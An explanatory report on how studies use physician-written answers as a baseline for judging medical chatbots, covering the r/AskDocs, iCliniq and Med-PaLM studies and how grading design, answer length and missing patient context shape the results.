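# Physician-written answers as a baseline for judging medical chatbots: scenario detail, audience and variation among physicians

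## What a physician baseline is and what it is meant to show

A physician baseline is a set of physician-written answers to medical questions, which researchers compare with a chatbot's answers to the same questions. These are most often lay questions, which people without medical training ask in everyday words and usually in a single line. The chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types.

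*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 43 million patients in the United States ask chatbots about their health at least once a month. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025. Communication with patients and patient education made up 17% of the tasks in those studies.

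A study of medical chatbots may include physicians' answers because a chatbot's score is hard to interpret alone. If graders give its answers an average of 4.4 out of 5, they could be excellent, or they could be worse than what a family doctor writes between appointments. Having the same graders score physicians' answers to the same questions on the same scale provides a comparison.

### Why a lay question has no answer key

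Questions in a medical licensing exam include all the information the candidate needs to answer them. Draelos and colleagues reprint one about a 46-year-old woman with double vision. It lists her pulse, blood pressure, the state of her thyroid and the results of an eye examination, followed by the answer options. Exactly one option is right, so a computer can mark the reply.

They set it beside questions that a search engine suggests to the public, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" The right advice depends on the baby's age, which the question leaves out. An infant under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. One good answer might open with that threshold. Another might first ask how old the baby is, and a third might explain fluids and warning signs and put the threshold in the middle. Nobody can list all the acceptable answers in advance, or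 all the dangerous ones. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) likewise say that for free text in general there may be no single correct output.

So the researcher has to decide what will count as success. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) calls this "ground truth" and defines it as the reference standard or the criteria for successful performance. For a lay question, ground truth is less fixed than the term suggests, because it depends on which of broadly three methods the researcher chooses.

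### Three ways to judge an answer

The simplest method is an absolute rating, in which a grader (a physician in most studies, a lay person in some) reads an answer and gives it a mark or puts it in a category. Draelos and colleagues asked four public chatbots 222 questions, almost all in late 2024, and physicians marked each of the 888 replies as acceptable or problematic. The share marked problematic ranged from 21.6% to 43.2% depending on the chatbot, though those models have long since been replaced. "Acceptable" meant as good as a written answer from a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty. The researchers collected no such physician answers, so every grader had to imagine one.

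Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often physicians' own answers are unsafe. They suppose the rate is far below 5%, the rate for the safest chatbot in their test, because a physician usually knows the patient and has the medical record. This guess may well be right, but checking it would require actual answers from physicians.

A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, which experts usually write beforehand. For the feverish baby, one criterion might award points for mentioning the three-month threshold and another might subtract points for suggesting a remedy that is unsafe for infants. It tends to be easier to check whether an answer contains a given warning than to judge whether the answer is good, and a second language model can apply the list to thousands of answers at low cost. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of. Draelos and colleagues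 object that one rubric-based test penalises unsafe advice only if clinicians had listed that particular advice as unsafe, when the ways of giving bad medical advice are, in their view, essentially limitless.

The remaining option is to compare the chatbot's answer with one that a physician wrote, which researchers can do in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is to treat the physician's text as a model answer and measure how closely the chatbot's text resembles it. McKinney and colleagues describe the software usually used for this. Some measures count the short runs of words that two texts share, which penalises a correct answer in different words. Others compare overall meaning and can miss a "not" or a wrong number. With this method, a chatbot loses marks for improving on the physician's answer. The second way is to have graders judge both texts, so the chatbot can score higher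 than the physician. The claim that chatbots match or beat doctors requires a physician baseline of this second kind.

Graders who compare a chatbot's answer with a physician's still need a scale or a list of criteria, so a physician baseline supplements those two methods.

### Where expert review sits in current practice

The framework in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026) gives a fair idea of how developers now combine these methods. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, recommend three kinds of test for every health application: multiple-choice benchmarks, automated graders that apply a written rubric, and expert human review. They score each kind for how easily a developer can repeat it and scale it up, giving benchmarks four plus signs, automated graders three, and expert review one. For realism, the order is reversed.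 Benchmarks lack the complexity of real questions and expert review comes closest to it, so they call expert review the highest-quality validation. Developers also have to check the automated graders against human judgement.

In this framework's expert review, clinicians either rate the AI's answers for accuracy, safety and usefulness or attack the system to find where its safeguards fail. Neither task involves writing their own answers, so a study has to add the comparison with physicians as an extra step. That step takes physicians' time twice, once to write answers and once to rate them. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also warn that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more, so even expert review, the most trusted layer of the framework, is noisy.

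### The comparison, step by step

Researchers first choose the questions, which can come from search suggestions, public forums where physicians have already replied, or the patients of a real service. *CQA-Eval* (2025) used a random sample of 100 questions that patients had written on K Health, a commercial platform for online care. The results apply to the kind of question chosen, so a chatbot that does well on search suggestions might do worse on the long, worried messages that people send to their own doctor.

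Next, the researcher either collects existing physician answers or recruits physicians to write new ones. An author physician is a physician who writes answers for the baseline. A researcher who recruits physicians has to decide how much time they get, whether they can look things up, and what they know about the patient. A physician's answer can be anything from two lines by a busy doctor to a carefully researched page.

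The researcher then puts the same questions to the model, which also involves choices. Draelos and colleagues typed in the bare question, as a patient would. The *CQA-Eval* researchers told two models to stay within 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer in the collection. Both still wrote more than the physicians on average. GPT-4's answers averaged 124 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 106 for the physicians. A cap at the physicians' maximum does not make the average lengths equal, and graders may well favor longer answers simply because they are longer. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so McKinney and colleagues recommend repeated runs.

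Before grading, the researcher hides the source of each answer, which is called blinding, and shuffles the order. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, the two people who collected the replies did no grading, and the graders saw each reply labeled only with a random identifier. Blinding doesn't hide an answer's style, so a grader who has read enough chatbot prose can probably still guess the source. A study can check this by asking graders to guess and counting how often they are right.

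Grading comes in two forms. In independent rating, the grader scores each answer without seeing the other. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and says which is better on a stated point, such as which leaves out more important information. Independent rating shows how good each answer is, but a strict grader and a lenient one will give the same text different marks. Pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem because the same person judges both answers together, but it cannot show whether both were poor. The choice of method may affect the result. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 both ways. Independent rating on 140 questions did not clearly separate the model's answers from physicians' answers, while pairwise comparison on 1,066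 questions did. The larger sample could account for some of that difference.

Last, the researcher computes the difference between the model and the physicians. With independent ratings, this is the grade of the model's answer minus the grade of the physician's answer, averaged over all the questions. With pairwise comparison, the researcher compares the share of questions on which graders preferred the model's answer with the share on which they preferred the physician's, and reports ties separately.

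*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared 144 chatbot answers with 144 clinician answers in diabetes counselling for patients who wear a continuous glucose monitor. Each answer received three ratings. The chatbot averaged 4.37 on a 5-point scale and the clinicians 3.58, an estimated difference of 0.782 (95% confidence interval 0.692 to 0.872). The chatbot's answers were longer, but the gap remained after adjustment for word count. The gap was largest for empathy, at 1.062. Raters flagged major safety concerns equally often for the chatbot and the clinicians, in 3 of 432 ratings each.

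### Three claims a result might support

If a study of this kind favours the model, the most modest conclusion is that these graders rated its answers to these questions higher than the particular physician-written answers they were shown. To support that conclusion, a researcher needs enough questions, effective blinding and competent graders. The diabetes study makes a good case for this limited claim.

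Headlines usually go further and say that the model beats what a typical physician would write. That claim covers physicians who weren't in the study, so it requires that the physicians who wrote the answers resemble them and worked in ordinary conditions. Suppose five physicians answer the same question, and graders give their answers 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 3.6. The model's answer gets a 4, which puts it 0.4 ahead of the typical physician. A study that recruited only the physician who scored 2 would find the model two points ahead, and one that recruited only the physician who scored 5 would find it one point behind. These chance differences mostly average out when a long list of questions is divided at random among many physicians, but not when two or three physicians write all the answers.

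Whether a model does better than physicians can also depend on which physicians count as typical. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, the journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 study, ran a pilot with 20 questions that specialists had sent to a hospital consultation service. Specialists preferred the model's answers to those of generalists 65% of the time, but preferred other specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. Twenty questions is a very small sample, and these were not lay questions. In the review by Chen and colleagues, models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and on the humans' level of training.

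The most ambitious claim is that the model beats the care a patient would otherwise get. No set of physician-written texts, however large, can establish this, because a real patient's alternative is rarely a text from a stranger. It may be a message from a doctor who knows the patient and has the record open, as Draelos and colleagues point out, in which case the baseline understates the quality of real care. It may also be a nurse practitioner, a web search or a three-week wait. Singhal and colleagues (2025) note that non-physicians deliver much of everyday care and that physicians are scarce in many parts of the world. In those settings, the baseline overstates the quality of the care patients have, so a model could improve on that care even if it writes worse answers than a typical physician. Each successive claim requires more evidence, but proving one does not prove the one before it.

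A researcher who wants to make this claim also has to find out what patients do after reading an answer. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis health advice*, which rated five chatbots, concludes that such ratings do not establish user comprehension or clinical effectiveness. Direct evidence would come from a trial that assigns some people to the chatbot and others to their usual care, then follows their health. Such trials are rare. Of the 4,609 studies that Chen and colleagues found, 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

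### Three things the usual comparison leaves open

It is hard to generalize from a study's physician answers to those of a typical physician, largely because most designs leave three factors uncontrolled. Singhal and colleagues, who developed Med-PaLM 2, named all three as limits of their own study in 2023. The physicians who wrote its answers had no clinical scenario, meaning the facts about the patient and setting that bear on the right answer, such as age, medicines and access to care. They knew little about the recipient, the person the answer is for, beyond an instruction to write for a lay person of average reading comprehension. They also wrote only one answer per question, which hides inter-physician variation, the differences between physicians' answers to the same question. Any of these factors can shift the result without any change in the model. A physician who pictures a healthy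 adult may write a short, reassuring answer, and a grader who pictures a frail patient on blood thinners may mark it down for what it omits. A long, thorough answer that suits one reader may overwhelm another. With only one physician answer per question, readers can't tell whether the model beat a strong answer or a weak one.

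## Answers taken from public question forums

The easiest way to build a physician baseline is to copy answers that physicians have already given to strangers on public websites, where they have been answering questions for years. A researcher then only has to put the same questions to a chatbot and grade both sets of answers. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, did this with ChatGPT three weeks after its release, and later studies still compare their own results with those in that paper.

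### The r/AskDocs study

Ayers and colleagues took questions and physicians' answers from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on the discussion site Reddit that had about 474,000 members. Anyone can post a question or reply. Moderators check the credentials of members who say they are health professionals, and a tag beside each reply shows those credentials, such as "physician". The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with one member's question and a verified physician's reply. They left out replies from other health professionals and lay members because they expected physicians to write better answers. In 13 exchanges, a second physician also replied. The main analysis used only the first physician's reply, and including the second hardly changed the results.

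On 22 and 23 December 2022, the researchers pasted the full text of each question into a fresh ChatGPT session and saved the reply. ChatGPT was then running GPT-3.5, which has long since been replaced. Five of the study's authors, all clinicians, graded the replies, with three grading each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. They saw the question and both replies in random order, with revealing phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. Each grader picked the better reply, then scored both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy or bedside manner. The researchers averaged the three graders' scores.

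Graders preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 75.0 to 81.8). The scores pointed the same way.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Replies of good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Replies of less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean empathy | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 4.6% | 45.1% |
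| Mean length | 52 words | 211 words |

In one of the six exchanges the paper prints, a person had run into a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any of them developed within 24 hours. The chatbot wrote several paragraphs around a similar list. Graders scored the physician slightly higher for information (4.67 against 4.33) and much lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all three preferred the chatbot. In another exchange, a person had been coughing for three or four weeks. The chatbot scored higher on both scales, but two of the three graders preferred the physician, who had suggested that it might be mild asthma and worth trying an inhaler. The graders' overall preference evidently wasn't just the sum of the two scores. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media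 Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, called the question of which reply is better "rather vague".

Because the physicians wrote so little, Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained the preference for the chatbot. Graders still preferred the chatbot, but the preference fell to 71.4% against physician replies longer than the median and to 62.0% (54.0 to 69.3) against the longest quarter. However, the longest quarter of physician replies starts at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's replies ran to 168 words or more. The check therefore mostly compares very short physician replies with slightly longer ones, not physician and chatbot replies of equal length. James Davenport, a professor of information technology, told the Science Media Centre that it wasn't clear an equal-length comparison would favour ChatGPT. The downward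 trend makes his doubt reasonable, though physicians who write more may also take more care, and graders may have been responding to that care rather than to the length.

### Why the researchers used public data

Messages from a real clinic would have been a more natural source, but Ayers and colleagues could not use them because ChatGPT did not then comply with HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. Removing identifying details would have made the messages legal to use, but it might also have changed the questions and therefore the chatbot's answers. Using public data also allowed other researchers to repeat and criticise the work. The study had some urgency because press reports suggested that physicians were already using chatbots without any evidence of how well they performed.

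These are good reasons to use Reddit replies as the baseline in a first study, but they don't make those replies representative of anything else.

### Volunteers who choose their questions

Physicians who reply on r/AskDocs are unpaid and writing to strangers, and they cannot examine the patient or open a medical record. Posts do contain more detail than a search query would. Under the forum's rules, quoted in *AskDoc* (Gupta, 2025), posters are asked to give their age, sex, height, weight, race, main complaint and its duration, existing conditions, medicines with doses, and any smoking, drinking or drug use. About nine in ten posts gave an age, and about nine in ten gave a gender. The questions in the 2023 study averaged 180 words.

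The computer scientist Nello Cristianini defended the comparison as fair because neither the physicians nor ChatGPT had any other information about the patient. But a physician has to give up free time to write a longer reply, while a chatbot's user can get one with no extra effort. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall looked for signs of this difference in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025). Eleven trained students coded 65 of the original pairs of replies without knowing who had written each one. On a 3-point scale for seeming hurried, the physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11.

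The setting also affects tone. Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023), in *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal that published the study, point out that the physicians were writing in the style of a social network and nobody had asked the chatbot to do the same. Physicians also score slightly lower on empathy than other people on the forum. Nobles, Leas and colleagues (2020), in *Examining Peer-to-Peer and Patient-Provider Interactions on a Social Media Community*, which shares three authors with the 2023 study, used a rough proxy for empathy: how closely a reply matches the post in its use of small words such as pronouns and articles. Physicians scored two to three points below other commenters on a 100-point scale, whether they were replying to men or women. A low empathy score for physicians on r/AskDocs therefore partly reflects how they behave on that forum.

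Physicians there also choose which posts to answer. Nobles and colleagues analysed 190,974 posts from 2013 to 2018 and found that a post had a 71.6% chance of getting a reply but only an 11.2% chance of getting one from a physician. Gupta found that nearly half of 177,850 posts between January 2020 and May 2022 received no comment. The 2023 sample contains only questions that a physician had decided to answer, and how these differ from the rest is largely unknown. A physician short of time may pick a post that can be answered quickly, which would make the baseline replies short and the questions easy. Another may pick a post that sounds alarming. The available evidence concerns the posters. Nobles and colleagues found that sex and race made almost no difference to the chance of a physician's reply, while Gupta found that posts about people over 60 drew an average of 1.05 physician comments,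 against 0.7 for all posts.

Sampling only the posts that physicians chose to answer may well make physicians look worse than they are in a clinic, where they can't skip the questions that need a long answer. But it also hides the forum's biggest weakness, which is that most people who post there get no answer from a physician. For them, the alternative to a chatbot was another member's opinion or no reply.

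A forum baseline can also rest on very few people. In Nobles and colleagues' data, 356 physicians wrote 83,180 comments, about 234 each. On the health site WebMD, three physicians gave 51% of the answers in 2010, according to *Analysis of Free Online Physician Advice Services*. A random sample of answers from such a site mostly reflects the habits of its most active physicians. Ayers and colleagues say each of their exchanges contains a "unique physician's answer". If this means that no physician appears twice, their baseline covers 195 people, which is a strength. Less is known about who those people were. As of January 2020, the moderators accepted a medical ID, a diploma or other proof, did not recheck it, and let physicians word their own tags, so a dermatologist might appear as "dermatologist" or just as "physician".

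### Graders, scales and the missing relationship

Ayers and colleagues list most of the standard objections themselves. Their graders were co-authors, which could have biased them, and blinding probably did little to prevent this because one reply was typically four times as long as the other. Davenport thought length and style "surely made it obvious in practice". The paper reports no test of whether graders could guess the source.

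Nobody had tried out or validated the two scales beforehand. The researchers concede that graders may have mistaken length for empathy, and the graders gave no separate score for accuracy. The lack of an accuracy score matters in one printed example, about a swallowed toothpick. The physician said that it had probably passed into the intestines. The chatbot said that without symptoms it was safe to assume that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport judged the physician's statement more accurate, but all three graders preferred the chatbot's reply and gave it 4.67 for quality, against 3.33 for the physician's.

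Graders scored the physician's and ChatGPT's replies with both in view, so the scores are not independent. A 50-word reply that would look adequate alone may look thin beside a 200-word reply on the same subject. The physicians' average of 3.26, just above "acceptable", therefore depends partly on what ChatGPT wrote.

Ayers and colleagues call their reliance on forum exchanges the study's main limitation, because a patient's own doctor may draw on an established relationship when replying. Patients also write to their doctors about refills, test results and earlier appointments, which a forum can't help with. The researchers proposed only that chatbots might draft replies for clinicians to edit, and that randomised trials should test whether this helps. The study gives decent support for running such trials, but very little for the claim that ChatGPT answered patients better than their own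 doctors would have.

### Paid replies on a telehealth site

Physicians write differently on other sites. For *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) randomly drew ten exchanges from each of ten specialties on iCliniq, a telehealth website where people can pay to ask verified physicians questions and anyone can read the anonymised exchanges. In May 2025 they put the same 100 questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no special instructions and with memory of earlier chats switched off.

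Two of the researchers classified the sentences and phrases in every reply as neutral or as one of six emotions (anger, compassion, fear, guilt, hope and sadness), then ranked the categories by how much of the reply each took up. They also calculated two readability scores based on sentence length and syllables per word. A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means easier text, and a score of 30 to 50 suits a college student. The Flesch-Kincaid score is a US school grade. The researchers did not grade the replies for quality or correctness.

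| | Physicians | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 193.5 | 476.5 | 889.1 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 51.9 | 45.8 | 39.9 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Replies with compassion ranked second | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Replies with hope ranked second | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Replies with fear ranked second | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Replies with only one category | 13 | 0 | 1 |

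Neutral content ranked first in all 100 physician replies and in 99 from each chatbot. The physicians' replies were the easiest to read, though still well above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials. Two differences from the physicians in the second-ranked emotion were statistically significant. GPT-4o offered hope less often, and Gemini's odds of expressing fear were 3.3 times as high. Compassion did not differ significantly, but it was worded differently. Physicians tended to write "I understand your concern", while a chatbot might write "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated". The tests on second-ranked emotions exclude the 13 questions to which physicians gave entirely neutral replies, because the statistical model could not handle them. The tests therefore probably understate how neutral the physicians'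 replies were.

The physicians' word count is the most useful number here for judging the Reddit study. Physicians on iCliniq wrote nearly four times as much as those on r/AskDocs, and about as much as ChatGPT did in 2022. The questions and years also differ, so payment may not be why the iCliniq answers were longer. Still, if Ayers and colleagues had drawn their baseline from iCliniq, ChatGPT might have had hardly any advantage in length.

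### When the physician asks first

Burns and colleagues noticed that the physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, presumably to gather the history a doctor would take at the start of a visit. They did not report how often this happened. The chatbots also asked questions, but rarely instead of answering. When an exchange continued, the researchers kept only the first question and first reply, as most studies of this type do.

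In the earlier example of the baby with a high fever, the physician asks the baby's age, the parent answers that she is seven weeks old, and the physician says to take her to an emergency department now. This is excellent advice, and the parent had to read only two lines to get it. If a study keeps only the first reply, the grader sees just "How old is the baby?" and can hardly give it more than a 1 or a 2 for quality of information. A chatbot answer that covers every age in 400 words, with the rule for young infants somewhere in the middle, might get a 4. The physician would score lower because the grader never sees the advice, which had to wait until the physician knew the baby's age.

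The same cut distorts measures that involve no grading. A reply made up of questions is short and emotionally neutral, which Burns and colleagues suggest is one reason physicians' replies more often contained only neutral content.

This probably had little effect on the 2023 result. Ruben and colleagues reviewed the same 195 exchanges and found 12 with a reply that asked for further information. Those account for 36 of the 585 evaluations. Even if graders had preferred the chatbot in all 36, leaving them out would lower the chatbot's share of preferences only from 78.6% to about 77%. The effect could be much larger on iCliniq, where people have paid and a conversation is normal, but it can't be estimated without a count of such replies.

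A physician who asks a question on a forum before giving advice may never get a reply. Women who posted on r/AskDocs were the most responsive group by gender in Gupta's data, yet they replied to commenters in only 56.6% of cases. For a seven-week-old with a fever, a physician who asks the age and also states the rule for young infants has done better than one who only asks, so a low score for the question alone is partly deserved. Even so, a study shouldn't treat the question as the physician's whole answer. Ruben and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding such exchanges, but that removes the cases in which someone thought the missing information mattered.

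### Repeats with new graders and newer models

Ruben and colleagues also ran the most direct repeat of the 2023 study. They kept the original texts, including the GPT-3.5 replies, and recruited 1,454 lay people online, each of whom read a single question with a single reply, so the ratings were independent. The chatbot again scored higher on both empathy and quality. When the paired replies were compared directly, it averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians 2.60. The researchers had labelled each reply as a physician's or a chatbot's, sometimes falsely, and the chatbot's replies scored about one point higher for empathy under either label. Both gaps are smaller than the clinicians' 1.5 points in 2023. Seeing the replies side by side may therefore have exaggerated the difference in empathy, though the change from clinicians to lay people could also explain the smaller gaps. For quality,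 the gap was 0.84 or 0.97 depending on the label, close to the original 0.87, so the side-by-side format does not seem to have created that difference.

The pattern held with newer models. In June 2025, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues collected 50 recent r/AskDocs questions, each with its most upvoted physician-tagged reply, for *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026). They put the questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that August. Four medical practitioners judged every reply in ten categories, such as accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy. More than 90% of their ratings were positive for Gemini in nine categories and for GPT-5 in seven. At least 45% of their ratings of the physicians' replies were negative in nine categories. The physicians did significantly worse than the chatbots in every category except giving references.

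This doesn't prove that the gap has widened, because the scales are too different. The instructions also suit long replies. Graders first imagined an expert answer, then based the rating in each category on the most serious flaw, so a two-line reply with one important omission would be rated poorly. As in 2023, the graders were members of the research team. Cornelisse and colleagues say they included the physician replies as examples of what is publicly available, not as a benchmark of physician performance.

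Outside r/AskDocs, chatbots usually keep their lead in empathy, but their lead in quality is less consistent. The meta-analysis *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* puts the empathy lead at about one standard deviation across studies. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, a study of rare diseases, four experts rated answers to 103 patient queries and gave GPT-4 and physicians the same median score for correctness. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* used messages from people with cancer. A patient panel saw little difference between the chatbot's and physicians' replies to educational questions, but on medical decisions it rated 45% of the physicians' replies as mostly or fully complete, compared with 15% of the chatbot's.

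*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, on inflammatory bowel disease, allows the closest comparison with the 2023 study because it reports both a preference and a quality score out of 5. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT in 48.4% of 1,578 evaluations, which is no clear preference. ChatGPT scored 3.98 for quality, slightly below the 4.13 it had received on the Reddit questions. The doctors scored 3.95, compared with 3.26 for the Reddit physicians. The scores are only roughly comparable because different people graded different questions. If they are taken at face value, ChatGPT's lead shrank from 0.87 to 0.03, and more than four fifths of that change came from better physician answers.

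## Answers physicians write for a study

A researcher who wants more control than a public forum allows can recruit physicians to write new answers. The researcher picks the questions, so physicians can't skip tedious ones, and decides how much time they get, what they may look up and what they know about the reader. Google did this in 2023 to test two medical chatbots, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Both models are obsolete, so their scores show little about what a chatbot can do now, but researchers still build on the way Google obtained and graded the physicians' answers.

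### The Med-PaLM protocol

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), Singhal, Azizi and colleagues tested Med-PaLM on 140 lay questions. They drew 100 from HealthSearchQA, a list of 3,173 questions they had compiled by entering conditions and symptoms into a search engine and saving the questions it suggested. A typical one is "Is blood in phlegm serious?" Another 20 came from LiveQA, a set of questions people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and 20 from MedicationQA, which covers medicines.

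LiveQA and MedicationQA included reference answers, but the researchers didn't use them because many came from automated tools or from non-clinicians such as librarians. Instead, they asked a panel of physicians to write one new answer to each question.

In the Med-PaLM 2 paper, which reused the procedure, Singhal and colleagues report that the physicians had no time limit and could consult reference works. They wrote for a lay person of average reading comprehension and had no clinical scenario. A physician answering the question about phlegm therefore didn't know whether the patient was a 25-year-old with a cold or a 70-year-old smoker.

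A different panel of nine clinicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and India then independently graded the physicians' and the models' answers without knowing the source. Each answer had one grader. Five lay people in India separately judged whether each answer was helpful and whether it addressed the question.

Unlimited time and reference works should make these answers better than what a doctor types between appointments, so a model that matches them has done better than routine practice, at least if the physicians used the time. The length of their answers gives some reason to doubt that they did. The average was 343 characters, or 50 to 60 words, about the same as the replies unpaid volunteers wrote on r/AskDocs, although search-engine questions are much shorter than Reddit posts and may need shorter answers. A study that counts unlimited time in the physicians' favour should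 still record how long they spent.

The model also had better preparation than the physicians. Before the test, five clinicians wrote exemplary answers to other questions from the same collections, discarding any question they felt they couldn't answer ideally. Google used the remaining 65 examples to tune Med-PaLM. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians who wrote the baseline answers saw no examples of answers that graders would rate highly or poorly. Neither paper's main text gives the number of these physicians, so it is hard to tell how much the baseline depends on a few people's habits.

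### Med-PaLM against the physicians

The table shows the main results, with those of Flan-PaLM, the general model that Google tuned to make Med-PaLM.

| Share of answers | Physicians | Med-PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 92.9% | 92.6% | 61.9% |
| With inappropriate or incorrect content | 1.4% | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| Omitting important information | 11.1% | 15.3% | 47.6% |
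| Potentially harmful | 5.7% | 5.9% | 29.7% |
| Helpful, according to lay graders | 91.1% | 80.3% | 60.6% |

Med-PaLM's answers agreed with consensus about as often as the physicians' did, with a gap of 0.3 points, or less than half an answer out of 140. But about 26 of Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content, compared with about 2 of the physicians'. Since 92.6% of the model's answers agreed with consensus and 18.7% contained such content, at least 11% must have done both. A study that reported only agreement with consensus would therefore have missed the model's main weakness.

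Tuning reduced omissions by about two thirds but slightly increased incorrect content. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning led the model to write more detailed answers, which omit less but have more chances for error. The same trade-off appears in the comparison with physicians.

Lay graders judged that 94.4% of Med-PaLM's answers and 95.9% of the physicians' answers addressed the question, so misread questions probably don't explain the physicians' lead of nearly 11 points in helpfulness. Each answer had only one grader, so small gaps in this table mean very little, but the gaps in incorrect content and helpfulness are large enough to take seriously.

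### Med-PaLM 2 in two kinds of test

For Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues repeated the independent rating on the same 140 questions, drawing graders from a pool of 15 physicians. Three of the 15 had written some of the baseline answers, but none graded their own, and eight to ten weeks passed between writing and grading.

Singhal and colleagues then added a pairwise comparison. According to the journal version, they sampled another 1,000 questions, mostly from HealthSearchQA, combined them with the earlier 140 and removed duplicates, which left 1,066. For each question, a grader saw the model's answer and a physician's in random order and chose between them on nine criteria, with ties allowed.

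The table compares the two tests on five of those points. For independent rating, it shows the share of answers with each feature. For pairwise comparison, it shows how often graders picked each side's answer as having more of that feature.

| Feature | Independent: model | Independent: physicians | Pairwise: model | Pairwise: physicians | Pairwise: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects consensus | 91.7% | 92.1% | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
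| Omits important information | 11.9% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| Extent of possible harm | 6.7% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Demographic bias | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| Inaccurate or irrelevant content | 10.0% | 2.9% | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |

The physicians' independent ratings differ slightly from those in the first paper. For example, their rate of inaccurate content is 2.9% instead of 1.4%, a difference of two answers.

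In the independent ratings, Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians did not differ significantly on any of the twelve points. In the pairwise comparison, the model did better on eight of nine points: the first four in the table, plus reading comprehension, recall of knowledge, reasoning and likelihood of harm. On the ninth, graders found inaccurate or irrelevant content more often in the model's answers. This point also had the largest gap in the independent ratings, although with 140 questions the gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

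### How a tie and a clear win can both be true

Singhal and colleagues call the independent rating "largely underpowered", meaning it had too few questions to detect differences of the size they observed. By a rough calculation, when each side has 140 answers and about 92% of them pass, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 6 points. The model would have had to pass on about 98% of questions to show a convincing lead. With 1,066 questions, a gap of a little over 2 points would be enough.

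But sample size can't be the whole explanation. The independent ratings put the physicians ahead by 0.4 points on consensus, while graders in the pairwise test chose the model's answer six times as often as the physician's. At that ratio, even 140 questions would have given the model about 102 wins and the physicians about 17, with the rest tied. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, so the two tests must have been measuring different things.

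Pairing removes the effect of lenient and strict graders. Suppose the model's answer deserves a 4 and the physician's a 3.5. A lenient grader adds half a point to everything, and a strict one takes off a full point. In independent rating, the lenient grader might give the physician's answer a 4 while the strict one gives the model's a 3, so the physician appears to be a point ahead. If the strict grader rates both, the model gets a 3 and the physician a 2.5, which preserves the model's half-point lead. Such errors mostly average out in independent rating, but only over many questions.

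This probably wasn't the main reason here, because the graders in the 140-question test agreed closely on most points, as measured by kappa, a common agreement statistic. The wording of the questions put to graders seems to have mattered more. In independent rating, graders judged whether an answer was in line with consensus, and nearly all the answers were. In pairwise comparison, they chose which answer better reflected consensus, so they could prefer one of two answers that had both passed. If every answer on both sides passed and graders slightly preferred the model's each time, independent rating would show a tie at 100% and pairwise comparison would show the model winning every comparison.

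The ratings for harm fit this explanation. When graders rated answers individually, they saw some possible harm in only 7.1% of the physicians' answers. In the pairwise test, they picked the physician's answer as potentially more harmful on 41.8% of questions. Unless the extra questions in the larger set were much more dangerous, most of those answers would have been rated harmless on their own. Perhaps the longer answer mentioned a warning sign, and omitting it from the other answer then looked like a risk. So the pairwise result is good evidence that graders preferred the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the physicians' answers were poor or that the difference would matter to a patient.

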